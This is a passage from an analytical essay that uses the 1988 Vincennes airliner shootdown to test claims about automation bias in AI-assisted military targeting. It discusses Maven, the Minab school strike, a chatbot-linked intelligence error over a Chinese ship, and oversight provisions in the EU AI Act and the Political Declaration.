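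The United States has long preferred to speak of "appropriate" human judgement rather than "meaningful" human control. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that no fixed level suits every weapon and situation, so "appropriate" can mean extensive judgement about a particular attack or a decision made well before it.

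Control suggests that someone can steer or stop the weapon as events unfold, but a commander can exercise judgement by deciding to switch on an automatic defence and then leaving it to work. The directive allows for this through an easier approval process for supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one at a time. The automatic modes that Singer described seem to belong in this category.

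The directive also requires realistic testing and interfaces that trained operators can readily understand. These requirements bring it closer to what the Vincennes crew needed than the word "judgment" suggests, and they partly match what Cummings proposed.

Varella (2026) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that the American delegation went further in March 2026, rejecting the term "human control" and suggesting "good faith human judgement and care". Rogers would meet the first half of that standard, because he used his own judgement and his superiors accepted that he honestly believed he was defending his ship. Whether he met the second half would depend on whether relying on an experienced adviser was enough care, as Crowe thought, or whether someone had to look at the altitude before he turned the key.

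## Using the case to argue about AI decision support

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that only informs or advises the people who decide. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways criticise this gap. They think such software has escaped scrutiny because officials wrongly presume it leaves human judgement intact. A prominent example of such software is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It combines intelligence from many sources, suggests targets and helps staff plan strikes. US forces reportedly used it extensively in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Several writers on that war have revisited the Vincennes shootdown.

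### The Vincennes in writing on the Iran war

In an article that Georgia Tech (2026) republished in March, Jon Lindsay, a scholar of international relations and former US Navy intelligence officer, described automation bias in targeting as an old concern. He gave three earlier cases: Vietnamese decoys often misled Igloo White, a computerised American network for finding supply lines; the Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988; and American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

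Only Igloo White clearly involved a machine passing on false information. Intelligence officers made the mistake in Belgrade, and Lindsay did not say what he thought the Vincennes crew had trusted too much. But his main argument does not depend on automation bias. He thought the success of decision-support systems in war depends more on the organisations that use them than on the technology. He suspected, for instance, that lax Israeli rules of engagement mattered more than automation bias in Gaza. The 1988 evidence fits this argument well, since naval officers wrote the "assumed enemy" order and Rogers arranged the watch.

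The law professor Crootof (2026) went further in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, calling automation bias "a primary cause" of the shootdown. She wrote that Aegis had mislabelled the airliner with a fighter's icon, and that the crew fired despite contrary data such as the aircraft's size. Like Singer, she mistakenly blamed the computer for a label that an operator had assigned. Her claim about size is also wrong, because the radar could not show how big an aircraft was.

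These errors don't undermine Crootof's conclusion, because she blamed the way the Pentagon chooses targets, whether or not AI was involved. She complained that the department had hired about 166 people for a programme to reduce civilian harm and then scrapped it.

In May, Kahn and colleagues cited the shootdown as a case of algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. In November, O'Connor (2026) wrote in the Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that there had been no AI "to speak of" in 1988 and that investigators had blamed overwhelmed people. Within nine months, writers had used the same event as an example of trusting a machine, of rejecting one, and of human error without AI. O'Connor's version is the closest to the Fogarty report, although it leaves out the displays.

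### The analogy step by step

Writers usually mention the Vincennes in passing, and readers have to work out the argument for themselves. Crootof, for example, brought it in just after writing that having a human in the loop "is not a solution". Spelled out, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A person has to decide under time pressure.
2. A machine supplies the picture on which the decision rests.
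3. The person cannot check that picture in the time available.
4. Human approval therefore adds little safety.

The first premise holds for 1988. Rogers had about four minutes, and he was fighting gunboats for most of them.

The second claim is only partly true. Aegis supplied the airliner's position, speed and altitude, but the airliner looked like an attacker because crew members reported that it was an F-14 and that it was descending.

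Whether the third holds depends on what needed checking. Nobody aboard could have determined the aircraft's type in time, but the adviser could have read its altitude from his console.

The conclusion therefore does not follow from the 1988 evidence. Human approval failed to protect the airliner partly because nobody made an available check. The remedy depends on whether officers can check a machine's picture. If they cannot, asking them to approve it is close to useless, and a military would have to slow the process down or restrict the weapon. If they can but don't, a rule that someone must read out the altitude before the captain fires might be enough.

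The argument also assumes that the machine's picture is wrong, though the people who make it rarely say so. An officer who cannot check a correct picture loses nothing by accepting it. The analogy is weakest on this point because the altitude in the Vincennes's computers was correct.

### Measurements and proposals

Aegis reported measurements such as altitude, speed and transponder codes. A second instrument can confirm a measurement, as the airliner's transponder confirmed the radar's altitude reading. Current systems also offer conclusions. According to Lindsay, Maven's algorithms pick out possible targets from satellite images and other intelligence, and Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, helps planners sort the information and set priorities. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a system that would give analysts a ranked list of targets, with confidence levels and estimates of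 civilian harm.

A proposal that a building is a military target may rest on images, old records and somebody's interpretation of both, and an error in any of these can make it wrong. Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors are often plausible but false outputs rather than obvious failures. An officer who doubts such a proposal has to find out what it was based on, whereas the Vincennes's adviser only had to look at a number.

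Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". A commander may carefully study every target on a list without asking what the software left out. The "assumed enemy" order had a similar effect in 1988, but everyone on the watch could know what it said.

The contrast has limits. A correct measurement can mislead someone who attaches it to the wrong object, as with the stray Mode II code. Modern systems also display measurements, including satellite images that analysts can inspect for themselves.

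### What carries over

Some features of the shootdown do not depend on whether the computer was right, including the way a report became more certain as people passed it on. A "possible F-14" became an "Iranian F-14" within about two minutes. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford, described a similar problem to Keating (2026) in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*. She said bad intelligence officers have always failed to tell colleagues how uncertain their sources were. She thought AI makes it easier to feel confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

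Even when checking is possible, it also takes effort. Radio work made it hard for the adviser in 1988, and the number of targets makes it hard for people using Maven. Kahn and colleagues report that, before the Iran war, American units using Maven did with 20 people what had taken more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. An extra ten-minute check on each of 1,000 targets would take 20 people more than eight hours each.

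Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to review targets. In September, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that witnesses had told Congress human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI.

Faster software can also help people check. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, reports that AI cut the time needed to get intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A working data link might have helped Rear Admiral Less in the same way in 1988.

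Less, too, was an outsider deferring to a better-equipped ship, as Commander Carlson of the Sides may have been. Allies who receive targets from an American system could be in the same position. Brennan mentions that the US command for the Middle East reportedly used a Maven-like tool to help Saudi Arabia develop targets in Yemen. A Saudi officer given a target without the intelligence behind it would have little to judge it by except the system's reputation.

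### The school at Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had hit the school with two cruise missiles, killing 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Counts of the dead vary, and Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that three missiles struck the compound and killed at least 165 people.

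The strike and its toll are well established, but AI's role remains unclear. On 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike, O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

Press accounts broadly agree that the Americans were working from old information. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times report on an internal US inquiry, which found that the school was mistaken for a military base because of outdated data. The inquiry called this a human error and denied that the technology was responsible.

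Albergotti came to the same view in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (March 2026), based on interviews with former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. The site had been a Revolutionary Guard compound and was probably on a target list that the US had compiled over decades. Analysts missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, and did not record publicly available information about the school. Albergotti thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have revealed it.

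A later Bloomberg investigation, summarised by EconoTimes, gave Maven a larger role. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven then included it in its recommended sites for the first day. They also said that some of the command's staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site beforehand, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts.

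These accounts can all be true. Human analysts may have left a wrong label in the records, Maven may have passed it on as a recommendation, and busy staff may have accepted it. Völkerrechtsblog doubts that anyone can separate human error from the systems that shape how people process intelligence. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI may amplify existing failures even if it didn't create the faulty intelligence. Both points are reasonable, but they describe a wider problem than automation bias. To establish automation bias, investigators would need to show that staff neglected or discounted better evidence because the recommendation came from Maven, since the same staff might have trusted the old target list just as much on paper.

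Automation bias is an error made by people who decide, so having a person take the final decision does not rule it out. It could still occur if, as Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign, said, humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot"; Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports his statement. The same applies to Minab, even if the retired general David Petraeus was right when he said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision there.

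According to Keating, Palantir has since changed Maven to re-examine the underlying intelligence before recommending a target. The change, like the Navy's 1988 plans for new displays, suggests that someone saw a defect, but it does not establish what caused the disaster.

Better evidence may be slow to appear. In July, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) cited three sources who said military leaders had held off on ordering an intelligence review that would normally help explain such a strike. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides. In 1988 the Pentagon published a censored report within seven weeks, and its data tapes let outsiders test what people said about Aegis, but nothing comparable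 is public for Maven.

### The report about a Chinese ship

During the same war, US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because intelligence indicated that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN reported on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources, that an analyst had misidentified the cargo in a report prepared with the help of AI. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) adds that the analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo, and that officials discovered the mistake shortly before the planned operation. Military aircraft were already in the air, according to Keating, and one source thought the episode had "almost started a war".

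Many outlets repeated the story, including a shipping news site, in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). But they were passing on CNN's account, so their reports don't further confirm it.

Keating wrote that the episode "would appear to be a textbook example" of automation bias. He acknowledged that CNN had not explained exactly how the analyst used AI, or how anyone found the error, and the label is premature without those details. The chatbot may have invented the nuclear connection, and the analyst may have believed it despite better evidence, which would be automation bias. Or the chatbot may have given a cautious answer that the analyst overstated, in which case a person distorted a sound output, as probably happened with the altitude on the Vincennes.

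If the officers who prepared the operation did not know that AI had helped write the report, they were trusting an analyst, much as the Vincennes's adviser trusted the men at the consoles. Somebody also found the mistake in time, which counts against the claim that human checks add little safety, unless the discovery was luck.

The conditions for automation bias show how far each case is from proof:

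| Condition | Minab | Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|
| A machine produced an output | Alleged: Maven recommended the site | Alleged: a chatbot helped to assess the cargo |
| The output was wrong | Yes, if Maven made the recommendation | The final report was reportedly false; the chatbot's answer is unknown |
| People relied on it | Alleged: some staff were overconfident in Maven | Plausible, but no details are public |
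| Better evidence was within reach | Yes, in public sources; the reviewers' time is unknown | Someone found the error; what the analyst could see is unknown |
| They would have trusted a person less | No public evidence | No public evidence |

If the allegations are right, both cases are better examples of automation bias than the Vincennes, because in both, people acted on a machine's false conclusion. Minab is the stronger example, since people involved in the review described too much confidence in the software. But the evidence of what the machines produced is much weaker than it is for the Vincennes. A writer can cite Minab as an alleged case of automation bias and the Vincennes as a possible one.

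### Article 14 and the Political Declaration

Some governments have tried to address automation bias through regulation. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Paragraph 4(b) also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

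Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this duty covers awareness of automation bias, not the bias itself. It also falls on providers, although some causes of the bias are outside their control, such as how an employer organises the work. The Act requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to competent people. Laux and Ruschemeier expect the awareness duty to be hard to enforce, because courts often could not establish what an unbiased person would have decided. They propose that the technical standards supporting the Act refer to current research on automation bias.

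The EU AI Act exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not cover a warship. If it had applied to the Vincennes, Article 14(4)(b) would have required RCA, the builder of Aegis, to help sailors stay aware that they might trust the system too much. That would have done little for the adviser, who trusted his colleagues, and a warning about computers might have given him another reason not to look at his read-out. The article's broader duty to design for effective oversight seems more useful, because it could have strengthened Jaffe's case for showing how fast a contact was climbing. But Article 14 concerns people overseeing a machine, and Rogers needed help checking what his crew told him.

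The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), which is not legally binding, does address armed forces. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. Under its training provision, which Kahn and colleagues quote, states should train everyone who uses military AI or approves its use to understand what the systems can and cannot do. The training is meant to help them make judgements suited to the context and reduce the risk of automation bias.

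Training of this kind might have helped in 1988. An identification supervisor who understood the range gate better might have moved it off the airfield before announcing an F-14. Admiral Less, who had to approve the engagement, might have known that Aegis could not recognise aircraft types, and therefore that "F-14" was somebody's judgement. He could then have asked what it was based on. These benefits would have come from knowing the equipment rather than from a general warning about automation bias, which reduced only one of the two kinds of error in Skitka's experiment.

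Neither provision would have required anyone to confirm the altitude before Rogers turned the key. Crowe came closer to what the ship lacked when he recommended that a senior member of the air-warfare team confirm important reports, whether they came from a computer or a sailor.
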